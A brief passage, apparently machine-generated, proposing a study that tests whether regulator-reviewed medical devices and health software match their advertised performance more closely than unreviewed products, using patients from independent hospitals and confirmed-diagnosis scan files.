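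Researchers could test whether reviewed products match their advertising more closely than unreviewed ones. They could choose 50 cleared devices at random, along with similar health software that never went through review, try each one on patients from hospitals that had no part in developing it, and compare the results with the advertised figures. For programs that read scans, hospitals already have much of the material needed in the files of patients whose diagnoses have since been confirmed.
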